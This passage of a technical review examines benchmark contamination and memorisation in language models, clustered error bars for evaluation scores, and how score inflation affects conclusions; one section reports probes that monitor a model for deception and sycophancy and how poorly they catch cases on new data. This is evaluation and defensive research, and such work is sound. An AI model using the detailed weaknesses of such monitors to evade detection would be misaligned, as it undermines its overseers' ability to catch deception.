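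| Base model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models. Exact copies helped the two Qwen models about as much on unseen mysteries. They also raised those models' accuracy on the copied mysteries to 99–100%, compared with 74% and 78% for semantic duplicates. The Qwen models had memorised the copies and also learned something about the other mysteries. The difference for Olmo 3 is less convincing because it did not appear after five passes, and about half of it came from a later decline in the model trained without duplicates.

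These experiments show that a modest amount of related material can raise a benchmark score, but not that the amount normally found in training data does. Four duplicates may be realistic for one mystery, but duplicates from this one small benchmark make up 5% of all the training examples. The gain extends to mysteries without duplicates, so this total probably matters more than the number per mystery. Olmo 3's real post-training data contained no MuSR duplicates. The MBPP duplicates are ordinary programming exercises, and learning from them may be useful well beyond the benchmark.

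### New versions of old problems

The regenerated mysteries resemble the altered arithmetic problems in GSM-Symbolic, but Spiesberger and colleagues trained on their new versions, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues tested on theirs. If a model solves the original problem but fails when the names and numbers change, it may have memorised the original. The new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder. An evaluator would have to match the size of the numbers and the number of steps, and rule out chance, before attributing the difference to memory.

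Good scores on new versions of test items don't prove that the model wasn't trained on siblings. Olmo 3 did as well on unseen mysteries as on those it had trained on, so replacing each test mystery with a new story would not have revealed that training. Likewise, a system that knows the template of an SQL query only needs to fill in another name. An evaluator needs new templates to detect knowledge of the template and not just memory of exact wording.

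### Familiar code repositories

Training on the projects in SWE-bench could help a model in two ways. The model might memorise the fix for a particular problem, or it might only become familiar with a project's code, such as Django's.

*SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 48 questions about each of 15 software projects, such as where a feature is implemented or why a method works as it does. Six language models, running as agents that could explore the code, averaged 68.59 out of 100 on twelve projects associated with SWE-bench and 64.98 on three from a newer collection. Peng and colleagues suggest that the gap may be related to less leakage in the newer collection.

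The gap of 3.6 points could easily come from the choice of the three newer projects, because scores vary so much between projects. Within the group of twelve, the averages ranged from 62.0 for pylint to 75.4 for Flask, and four were between 65 and 66, about the same as the three newer projects. The comparison is therefore compatible with an effect of familiarity but provides very little evidence for one.

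A more revealing test is to withhold the code and ask the model which file needs fixing. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the project's name and a description of the problem. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. On projects outside SWE-bench, no model exceeded 53%. The outside Python projects included NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are just as public and popular, so popularity doesn't explain the gap. Liang and colleagues also removed functions from files and asked models to write them. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the output matched the real fix for SWE-bench problems, compared with up to 18% for other benchmarks.

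In a similar experiment, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, tested two older models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They compared SWE-bench Verified with problems from five other Python projects in a collection called BeetleBox and with two sets from SWE-rebench, which regularly adds new problems. The results for Claude 3.5 depend heavily on what counts as success:

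| Problems | All files, description only | At least one file, description only | At least one file, with a list of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 74.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the first column, where the model did four to five times as well on SWE-bench. Differences in difficulty probably explain part of that gap. Naming every file is harder when a fix involves more than one, and the large differences between the first two columns for BeetleBox and SWE-rebench suggest that their fixes often involve several files. On the easier task of naming one correct file, the model did about twice as well on SWE-bench. When the model also received a list of the project's files, it did slightly better on the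 January 2025 problems than on SWE-bench.

The remaining twofold advantage is good evidence that the model memorised something, because it had to produce file names without seeing any. The advantage doesn't show whether the model memorised individual problems or just the layout of the projects. An agent with access to the repository can list the files, so the advantage may be smaller in ordinary use.

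*Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models memorise particular answers. It tested models on programmers' questions from Stack Overflow about code repositories. Some responses repeated the accepted answer almost word for word, including unusual phrases. The models also did much worse when told to ignore what they already knew, but this is weaker evidence because following that instruction would also mean setting aside legitimate knowledge of programming.

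### Disguising a repository

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to remove the familiarity while leaving the task the same. They reworded the description of each problem, renamed files and functions throughout the project, changed the order of functions within files and rewrote some of the code near the bug so that it still behaved identically. Django's QuerySet, for example, became LedgerSuite. A translation program converted the agent's commands back to the original names before running them, so the original tests could still check the fix. The agents solved these shares of the problems in SWE-bench Verified:

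| Model | Original | Only names changed | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | 42.3% |

Rewording the description alone changed nothing for the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek's score by two points. The new names caused most of the drop, so the agents apparently relied more on prior knowledge of the project than on recognising the problem's text. They also had to explore more, with DeepSeek's average number of actions rising from 46 to 100. On one Django problem, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

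Gemini had the largest drop, 14.4 points, and Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of memorisation. They found these problems by revealing each description to a model bit by bit and checking whether it supplied details it had not been given. By this standard, each model showed clear signs of memorisation on more than 65% of the problems and reproduced parts of the actual fix or tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it could have done from general knowledge of the project.

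The disguise could make the code harder for anyone to understand. QuerySet indicates that the object has to do with database queries, while LedgerSuite suggests accounting, so even a programmer who had never heard of Django would prefer the original. To check for this, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini attempt 110 problems reported after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise.

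This control is too small to be conclusive. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer problems when they were disguised. The same proportion of 19 would be four or five problems, a loss that could easily go unnoticed in a test this small. The newer problems were also much harder for the model, so the two sets differ in difficulty as well as familiarity.

The team's results on SWE-QA give another reason for doubt. When they disguised the three newer projects on which Peng and colleagues had found lower scores, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, mostly because of the new names, while DeepSeek's fell by only half a point. Either GPT-5.4-mini didn't know these projects well, in which case its loss must come mainly from the added difficulty, or it did know them, and they are a poor example of unfamiliar code. The 6 to 14 points on SWE-bench Verified are therefore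 best read as the combined effect of lost familiarity and less helpful names. A larger set of recent problems, from projects that didn't exist when the model was trained, could separate the two effects.

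## What do clusters do to the error bars of a benchmark score?

Clustering makes the usual error bars too narrow, though it does not bias the score of a model that has not been trained on items from the same sources as the test items. If a benchmark has ten questions on each of ten passages and several of the passages happen to be easy, dozens of questions become easier at once. The score therefore varies more across possible sets of questions than it would with 100 questions on 100 passages.

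The usual calculation ignores this extra variation. For $n$ questions marked right or wrong, with an average score of $\bar s$, the standard error is

$$SE_{\text{naive}} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar s(1-\bar s)}{n}}$$

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The formula assumes that the creators drew every question independently.

### The clustered standard error

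Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted a correction from the social sciences:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{naive}}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\neq j} e_{i,c}\,e_{j,c}}$$

Here $e_{i,c}$, the deviation of question $i$ in cluster $c$, is the score on that question minus the overall average.

The first term is the ordinary squared standard error. The second is a sum over every pair of different questions in the same cluster, where each pair contributes the product of its two deviations. The product is positive if the model did better than average on both questions or worse on both, and negative if it did better on one and worse on the other. The sum therefore grows when the model tends to succeed or fail together on questions in the same cluster. Dividing by $n^2$ converts it to the scale of an average over $n$ questions.

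If siblings are no more alike than other questions, the second term is close to zero and the naive standard error is right. If siblings always get the same score, each cluster counts as a single observation.

For large $n$, the formula amounts to adding up the deviations within each cluster, squaring each total, and dividing the sum of the squares by $n^2$. Suppose a model answers nine out of ten questions correctly on each of five passages, and five out of ten on each of five others. Its average is 70%, and the naive standard error is 4.6 points. Each passage's total is two above or below the average of seven, so the squares add up to $10 \times 4 = 40$. The clustered standard error is $\sqrt{40/100^2}$, or 6.3 points, and the interval widens from ±9.0 to ±12.4 points.

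Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. Miller recommends averaging the scores within each question before computing the standard error, and warns against pooling the answers as if they came from separate questions.

### Design effects in three benchmarks

Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, while MGSM has 250 school arithmetic problems, each in ten languages. The last three columns follow from his ratios:

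| Benchmark | Questions | Sources | Clustered ÷ naive standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 2,890 | 0.09 |

The design effect compares variances, so it is the square of the ratio of standard errors. For DROP this is $3.05^2 \approx 9.3$, and dividing the 9,622 questions by 9.3 gives an effective sample size of about 1,030. The design effect also equals $1 + (\bar m - 1)\rho$, the divisor in the earlier formula for effective sample size, which we can solve for the intraclass correlation $\rho$. DROP's average cluster size $\bar m$ is 16.4 questions per passage, so $\rho \approx 8.3/15.4 = 0.54$.

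This last step assumes that all clusters are the same size. If they aren't, $\bar m(1+v^2)$ should replace $\bar m$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their average. With $v = 0.5$, for example, DROP's correlation would be about 0.43. The effective sample sizes don't depend on this assumption, since they come directly from the measured ratios.

The correlation also limits how much a benchmark gains from more questions on the same passages. At a correlation of 0.54, a passage is worth at most $1/0.54 \approx 1.9$ independent questions, and DROP's 16 questions per passage are already worth about 1.8. Only new passages would make the score much more precise. RACE-H has a much lower correlation and fewer questions per passage, so clustering has little effect on its error bars. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals published with the Llama 3 models for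 reading-comprehension benchmarks are probably too narrow.

### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and analyse the differences. This usually gives a more precise comparison, because questions that are hard for both models no longer add noise. Writing $d_{i,c}$ for the difference on question $i$ in cluster $c$ and $\bar d$ for the average difference, Miller's clustered standard error is

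$$SE_{\text{paired, clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\sum_i\sum_j(d_{i,c}-\bar d)(d_{j,c}-\bar d)}$$

Here the sum includes each question paired with itself, so there is no separate naive term.

Miller illustrates the benefit of pairing with two models whose scores each have a variance of 1/12 and are correlated at 0.5. Pairing halves the variance of the difference in this example, because the covariance is 1/24 and subtracting it twice from 1/6 leaves 1/12. Miller instead reports a reduction of a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, and uses that figure to estimate that a benchmark needs 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. With the corrected variance, it needs about 727. A benchmark with clustered questions would need more, in proportion to the design effect.

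When two models are compared on the same items, the relevant design effect is the one for the item-by-item differences in their scores, which can be much smaller than the design effect for either model's score. If the same passages are hard for both models, that difficulty cancels out in the differences. Clustering matters only if one model's advantage over the other varies between passages.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) looked for such advantages on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Among neighbouring models in the top ten, three pairs (ranks four to seven) had differences that were clearly correlated within subjects, and accounting for this changed the conclusion about whether the benchmark could separate them. With an average of 859 questions per subject, a correlation of only 0.002 would multiply the variance by 2.7.

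### Resampling whole clusters

A *cluster bootstrap* also gives error bars that account for clusters, but it needs no formula, which helps with rankings and AUROCs. It repeatedly draws whole clusters with replacement, taking as many each time as the benchmark contains, and recalculates the result for each draw. The middle 95% of these results form the interval. The same method, applied to families of tasks, gives error bars for estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete.

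*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a software library that includes this bootstrap. Chandrahas also notes that the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, two common choices for percentages, assume independent items and so don't correct for clustering.

Wider intervals don't always change a conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research proposals by four language models in 200 research contexts, with six pairwise comparisons per context. Resampling contexts instead of individual comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking of the models was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

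Clustering mattered more in a benchmark of Indian financial regulation. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested twelve models on 406 questions based on 34 documents. Some questions ask whether two documents contradict each other, so he put any documents linked by such a question in the same cluster, which left 27 clusters. He then tested all 66 pairs of models, first resampling questions and then clusters:

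| Test | Questions resampled | Clusters resampled |
|---|---|---|
| Significant at the 5% level | 36 pairs | 29 pairs |
| Still significant after correction for 66 tests | 15–16 pairs | 11 pairs |

The second row uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. At the 5% level, nine pairs gained or lost significance. The number of significant pairs fell by seven, so eight must have lost significance and one must have gained it.

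Pall reports that clustering changed none of the comparisons he discusses as findings. This is only mildly reassuring, because six of the seven he lists were not significant to begin with. The seventh, between Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, remained significant at the 0.1% level.

The 27 clusters are also very unequal. The six largest contain 69% of the questions, and if questions within each cluster were almost perfectly correlated, the benchmark would carry about as much information as 11 clusters of equal size. The clustered error bars may therefore be somewhat too narrow. The scoring method added more uncertainty to the ranking than clustering did. When Pall replaced string matching with another language model's judgement of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from tenth place to first.

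### A single model for many comparisons

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, proposes fitting one statistical model to all the scores instead of testing each pair separately:

$$s_{i,c,m} = \mu + \alpha_m + u_c + \delta_{i,c} + \varepsilon_{i,c,m}$$

The score of language model $m$ on question $i$ in cluster $c$ is the sum of an overall average $\mu$, the model's advantage $\alpha_m$, the cluster's easiness $u_c$, the question's easiness within its cluster $\delta_{i,c}$, and noise. Statisticians call this a *mixed model* because it treats the advantages as fixed and the other effects as random draws.

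The evaluator first tests whether the models differ at all, then compares pairs with a correction for the number of tests. In a simulation with four equally good models, the six uncorrected pairwise tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time, compared with 4% after Bonferroni correction. The overall test found a false difference 5% of the time. On 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, 5 of the 15 pairs among six small language models differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards.

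The statistical model needs an easiness term for clusters and another for questions. When Mandujano Reyes included only the cluster term, the standard error of a comparison was 0.0157, because the statistical model did not account for every language model having answered the same questions. Adding the question term reduced the standard error to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from ordinary paired tests.

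The mixed model corrects each language model's own error bar for clustering, but not the error bar on the difference between two language models. It assumes that a cluster is equally easy for every language model, so this easiness cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from another, and it treats the remaining noise as independent. Mandujano Reyes presents Miller's clustered formula for differences as a special case of the mixed model, but the two agree only when the differences aren't clustered. An evaluator who suspects that some language models have an advantage on certain passages should add a random effect for each combination of language model and cluster.

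### When there are few clusters

All these methods use the clusters in the benchmark to estimate how much clusters vary, and the estimate is poor when there are only a few. It also tends to be too low, because the formula uses deviations from the benchmark's own average, which the same clusters determine. With a single cluster, the deviations always add up to zero, so the clustered standard error is zero however uncertain the score is.

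Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the problem on GSM-Symbolic, the benchmark with many versions of each arithmetic problem. He repeatedly drew 100 problems from varying numbers of templates and scored a small mathematics model on them. *Coverage* is the share of 95% intervals that contained the model's score on the full pool, so it should be about 95%:

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, items treated as independent | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
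|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The cluster bootstrap does much better, but still not well enough with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu drew 40 problems from eight, four, two or one of the repositories, and the bootstrap's coverage was 91%, 82%, 53% and 0% respectively.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, follows a guideline from economics that recommends about 50 clusters. The paper warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. No fixed number is safe for every benchmark, because clusters of unequal size make the tests less reliable. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, expect the standard methods to work well with 500 clusters of 10 to 50 observations each, but not when a few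 clusters are unusually large.

They describe several improvements. One replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t-distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. Another, the *jackknife*, leaves out each cluster in turn and estimates the standard error from the changes in the average. In the example with ten passages, these two adjustments together widen the interval from ±12.4 to ±15.1 points. They also recommend the *wild cluster bootstrap* as a routine check, which keeps every cluster but randomly reverses the sign of its deviations.

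A Bayesian interval is another option. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent quantities follow a bell curve. In their simulations, even with 100 independent questions, such 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With clustered questions and small samples, neither the naive nor the clustered version reached its intended coverage.

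Their alternative assumes that each cluster $t$ has its own success rate $\theta_t$, scattered around the model's overall accuracy $\theta$:

$$\theta_t \sim \text{Beta}(d\theta,\ d(1-\theta))$$

A small $d$ means widely scattered rates. The intraclass correlation in this model is $1/(1+d)$. A program draws 10,000 candidate pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from a prior distribution, which represents what is plausible before seeing the results. It then weights each pair by how well the pair predicts the number of correct answers in each cluster. The middle 95% of the weighted values of $\theta$ form the interval. In the simulations, this was the only method with the right coverage at all sample sizes, from 3 to 100 questions.

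The simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the distributions that the method assumes. The method still performed well when they changed the distribution of $\theta$, but they kept the distribution of $d$. That distribution implies strong clustering, with a median intraclass correlation of 0.59. DROP's correlation is close to this, at 0.54, but RACE-H's is only 0.09. A correlation of 0.09 corresponds to a $d$ of about 10, and the prior gives values that high a probability of less than 1 in 20,000. For a benchmark like RACE-H, an evaluator should use a prior that allows weaker clustering.

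Qiu estimates $\rho$ from a separate set of problems or from other systems' results, then multiplies the width of the naive interval by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$, where $m$ is the number of problems per source. On SWE-bench Verified, using the public results of ten other systems raised coverage to 94% or 95%, even with a single repository. On GSM-Symbolic, coverage rose to between 93% and 98% when several problems shared a template.

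The method worked less well for pass@16 (the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds), where coverage was only 76% with ten templates. The borrowed correlation may also be wrong for a particular system, because correlations vary between systems. Across 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, most lay between 0.007 and 0.073.

### Which groups count as clusters?

As with a split, the right grouping depends on which population the score is meant to describe. *GYROval* cites the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues, who argue that whether to cluster depends on how the data were sampled, and that correlation within groups does not by itself justify clustering.

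SWE-bench Verified shows how much this can matter. If the score describes new problems from the benchmark's 12 repositories, in the same proportions, there is no need to cluster by repository, and a score of 70% on its 500 problems has an interval of about ±4 points. If the score describes Python projects in general, the repositories are the clusters. Django alone supplies 231 problems, so even the median correlation that Qiu found between problems in one repository, 0.034, gives a design effect of about 5 and an interval of roughly ±9 points. The wider interval is only a rough estimate because the correlation comes from just 12 repositories.

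Qiu used another benchmark, MATH-500, to show that good coverage doesn't identify the cause of the extra variation. He divided its problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, and first drew test sets containing all the problems from 12 of them. Treating the combinations as clusters raised coverage from 58% to 95%, as if problems in each combination shared a source. But when he gave every test set the same mix of subjects and difficulties, naive intervals had 99% coverage, so the extra variation had come from the changing mix.

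When sources are nested, such as questions within passages within books, MacKinnon and colleagues describe two rules of thumb for choosing the level at which to cluster. One is to use the highest feasible level, and the other is to use the level that gives the largest standard error. They consider the second more cautious when the top level has few clusters, because clustering there may make the standard error much too small.

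Labelled sources may not capture all the correlation between items. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) found that models' results on different prompts were systematically correlated, partly because the prompts had similar meanings and partly because models tend to fail at the same things. Accounting for these correlations could change the rankings on major benchmarks.

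### Inflation and narrow intervals need separate corrections

Widening the interval leaves an inflated score unchanged. Suppose a detector gets 85% of 1,000 test items right under a random split but would get 75% right on new sources. The naive interval is ±2.2 points. If the design effect is 4, the correct interval around the random-split score is ±4.4 points, which still excludes 75%. Collecting four times as many items from new documents and splitting them the same way would shrink the interval back to ±2.2 points, but the score could still be far too high.

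A grouped split moves the score to about 75% but doesn't make the test items independent. Results for ten questions on one unfamiliar document still tend to be right or wrong together, so the evaluator needs an interval of about ±5.4 points instead of the naive ±2.7. Resampling clusters of finished predictions treats the detector as fixed. To include the uncertainty from which sources were in the training data, the developer would have to retrain the detector for each resample.

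*LUCID* (2026), a method for evaluating the steps in a model's reasoning, applies both corrections. It keeps all the steps from one problem in the same fold when fitting its model of the outcomes, which separates training from evaluation. It then sums the contributions of each problem's steps before calculating the standard errors, to account for the errors those steps share.

Leakage can also affect the correction for clustering. Qiu first divided the GSM-Symbolic templates at random within each difficulty level, using one part to estimate the correlation and the other to test the resulting intervals. The levels contain variations on the same original problems, so most of the originals in the first part also appeared in the second. When he kept each original in only one part, the results for single attempts hardly changed, but coverage for pass@16 with ten templates fell from 80% to 76%.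 Some of that drop may be due to the new estimate using 15 different originals instead of about 35.

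## Is the inflation large enough to change safety and capability conclusions?

The inflation that researchers have measured would rarely erase a signal altogether. It can reverse a close ranking, though, and even a few points can make a detector miss its required performance. It has little effect on an estimated growth rate unless it changes over time. Each conclusion has a different margin:

| Conclusion | Inflation that would overturn it |
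|---|---|
| A detector picks up a signal | More than its lead over chance or over a simple baseline |
| A system meets a required standard | More than its distance above the standard |
| System A beats system B | A's inflation exceeds B's by more than A's lead |
| A capability doubles every few months | Inflation that rises or falls substantially over the period |

### Evidence of a signal

A detector with no signal would have an AUROC of about 0.5. The three trained hallucination detectors that Sharma and colleagues tested all scored at least 0.677 under the split by question. On the stricter within-question AUROC, reported for TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP, they scored between 0.678 and 0.881. These results still support the claim that activations help to separate correct from false answers, at least for these models and datasets.

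The margin was smaller for the activation network on ScientistQA. With Qwen on all questions, its AUROC fell from 0.783 under the random split to 0.565 under the split by person, so about three quarters of its apparent lead over chance disappeared. In Shulman's drone recordings the whole lead disappeared, but there were only eight recordings, each with a single label.

A detector must beat a text-only baseline, rather than chance, to support the stronger claim that it uses information the text alone doesn't provide. Wang's probe for financial questions beat a probe on an untrained model by more than 0.10, and the inflation in that study was at most 0.03, so the claim still seems to hold. On HaluEval, shared vocabulary alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, so no detector could beat it by more than 0.02, and very little inflation would be enough to produce such a lead.

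### Rankings

When two systems are tested on the same data, only the difference between their inflations matters. If A leads B by $L$ points under a random split, and their inflations are $I_A$ and $I_B$, then

$$L_{\text{grouped}} = L_{\text{random}} - (I_A - I_B)$$

For Qwen on NQ-Open, HARP and LOTUS scored 81.0 and 91.1 under the split by answer. Subtracting their inflations of 13.3 and 11.9 points gives 67.7 and 79.3. Both scores fall substantially, but LOTUS's lead grows from 10.1 to 11.6 points because HARP's score was more inflated.

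The scores that Sharma and colleagues report under both splits allow the same calculation for every pair of trained detectors. Each cell gives the first detector's lead in points, under the split by answer and then under the split by question:

| Model and questions | LOTUS over HARP | LOTUS over ACT-ViT | HARP over ACT-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NQ-Open | +10.1 → +11.6 | +8.2 → +0.2 | −1.9 → −11.4 |
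| Qwen, TruthfulQA | +8.9 → +10.3 | +6.5 → +2.4 | −2.4 → −7.9 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | +1.6 → +2.9 | +0.5 → −1.1 | −1.1 → −4.0 |
| Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | +3.0 → +8.0 | +7.9 → +5.0 | +4.9 → −2.9 |
| Llama, NQ-Open | +5.4 → +4.8 | +4.6 → +2.4 | −0.8 → −2.4 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | +9.6 → +9.6 | +3.7 → +0.1 | −5.8 → −9.5 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | +1.4 → +2.2 | −0.2 → −3.1 | −1.6 → −5.3 |
| Llama, TyDiQA-GP | +4.4 → +7.5 | +5.4 → +3.1 | +0.9 → −4.4 |

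LOTUS beats HARP in all eight settings under either split, but three of the 24 orderings reverse between splits, all in comparisons with ACT-ViT. The clearest reversal is between LOTUS and ACT-ViT on TriviaQA with Qwen, where scores varied by no more than about 0.3 points from run to run. LOTUS's average lead over ACT-ViT also shrinks from 4.6 points under the random split to 1.1 under the grouped split. Grouping therefore changes the conclusion from a clear advantage for LOTUS to similar accuracy, although LOTUS still needs much less storage.

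Comparisons between a trained detector and an untrained method are the most vulnerable to inflation, because only the trained detector can benefit from siblings. One untrained method, *lexical similarity*, measures how closely a model's ten answers to a question agree in wording. It scored 66.0 on NQ-Open with Qwen. If it would score about the same on both test sets, HARP leads it by about 15 points under the split by answer. Under the split by question, the lead is only 1.8 points, less than the 2.2-point standard deviation of HARP's score across splits. A developer relying on the split by answer could therefore pay for labels and training that give almost no improvement in detection.

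Rankings can also reverse by a wide margin. With Qwen on all ScientistQA questions, the activation network beat the perturbation detector by 1.5 points under the random split but lost by 15.5 points under the split by person. The study also changed its evaluation procedure between the two splits, but a 17-point change is hard to attribute to that alone.

### Standards at low false-alarm rates

A developer who wants to monitor a chatbot usually needs more than a good AUROC. With a million conversations a day, even a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 10,000 false alarms. The developer needs to know how many real cases the detector catches at that rate, and small changes in AUROC can change that number a lot.

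Suppose the detector's scores follow a bell curve for positive cases and another of the same width for negative cases. The catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate is then

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - 2.33\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. This gives the following values:

| AUROC | Catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 83% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
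| 0.90 | 30% |
| 0.85 | 19% |
| 0.80 | 13% |
| 0.70 | 6% |

For LOTUS on TruthfulQA with Qwen, inflation raised the AUROC from 0.878 to 0.940. Under this approximation, the catch rate would appear to be 45% when it was about 25%. A stricter requirement of catching 80% of cases takes an AUROC of about 0.987, so a detector with a reported 0.990 would fail it if its score were inflated by more than 0.003. Nearly all the inflations measured for hallucination detectors were larger than that.

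Bajwa and Poesio (2026) measured catch rates directly in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect deception, high-stakes conversations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For deception, they used 306 true facts, pairing each once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to deceive. They cut the last five words of each fact so that the model could still complete it truthfully or falsely, and trained the probes only on the remaining text.

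They then tested each probe on held-out examples from its own dataset and on examples from elsewhere. The new deception data came from two collections of role-played scenarios, the new high-stakes data from real conversations, and the new sycophancy data from arithmetic questions. The last column gives the *precision*, the share of alarms that would be correct, if one case in 1,000 were positive. Each cell gives the held-out result, then the result on new data:

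| Behaviour and probe | AUROC | Catch rate at 1% false alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, attention probe | 0.996 → 0.755 | 94.4% → 7.3% | 8.6% → 0.7% |
| High stakes, logistic regression | 0.993 → 0.774 | 86.2% → 5.1% | 7.9% → 0.5% |
| Sycophancy, difference of averages | 0.976 → 0.879 | 86.2% → 20.0% | 7.9% → 2.0% |
| Sycophancy, attention probe | 0.974 → 0.861 | 86.5% → 5.0% | 8.0% → 0.5% |
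| Deception, difference of averages | 0.948 → 0.696 | – → 3.3% | – → 0.3% |
| Deception, logistic regression | 1.000 → 0.722 | – → 7.5% | – → 0.7% |

The attention probe learns which words to weight most. In the table, the logistic regressions average over all words in the text, and the difference-of-averages probes use only the last word. The held-out deception set had fewer than 100 honest examples, too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate.

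The precision follows from

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of cases that are positive, $r$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. For the deception probe in the fifth row, a million conversations would include 1,000 deceptive ones, and the probe would catch 33 of them. It would also flag 9,990 honest conversations. About 0.3% of the alarms would be correct, so reviewers would read roughly 300 conversations for every deceptive one they found.

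Even if the probe caught all 1,000 deceptive conversations, its precision would still be only 9% with 9,990 false alarms. A developer could remove most of the false alarms by sending the flagged conversations to a stronger and more expensive monitor. But that monitor would never receive the 967 deceptive conversations that the probe missed, so the low catch rate is the more serious failure for a first filter.

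Shared sources do not explain all of these drops, because the new data differ from the training data in format as well as origin, as in the tests that leave out whole datasets. The held-out deception examples also used facts that were absent from training, so the probe's success on them could not have come from memorised facts. Bajwa and Poesio found the smallest drops where the new data kept the training format. In one collection of 54 role-played examples, the deceptive and honest answers are identical and only the instructions differ, as in training. The difference-of-averages probe scored 0.959 on these, compared with 0.669 on the 742 examples where the answers differ.

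However, a probe can still miss most cases when the format stays the same. The arithmetic questions use the same template as the sycophancy training data, in which a professor states a belief and the model replies in one line. Bajwa and Poesio describe the AUROC as barely dropping on these questions, but the best probe caught 20% of cases instead of 86%. Some of the fall in detection may come from the change of subject, since judging whether a sum is right is a different task from judging which country a city is in.

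The catch rates are also very uncertain. The new deception data contain 398 honest examples, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about four false alarms, and the 3.3% catch rate corresponds to about 13 cases. The bell-curve approximation is also unreliable at this false-alarm rate, predicting a 21% catch rate for the attention probe on arithmetic, four times the actual figure. A developer who needs a particular catch rate has to measure it directly, on thousands of negative examples from many sources.

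Bajwa and Poesio suggest that larger models would give better results. They cite earlier work in which an attention probe on a 70-billion-parameter model reached about 0.96 on the same high-stakes conversations, compared with 0.755 for theirs. But in that earlier work, increasing the model size from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the AUROC only from 0.887 to 0.916. Differences in training data and procedure probably explain much of the remaining gap, so the low figures in the table don't show the limit of what probes in general can achieve.

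### Growth of AI capabilities

METR, a research non-profit, produces a well-known estimate of AI progress by measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Its benchmark contains many related tasks, so clustering could affect both the estimates for individual models and the trend over time.

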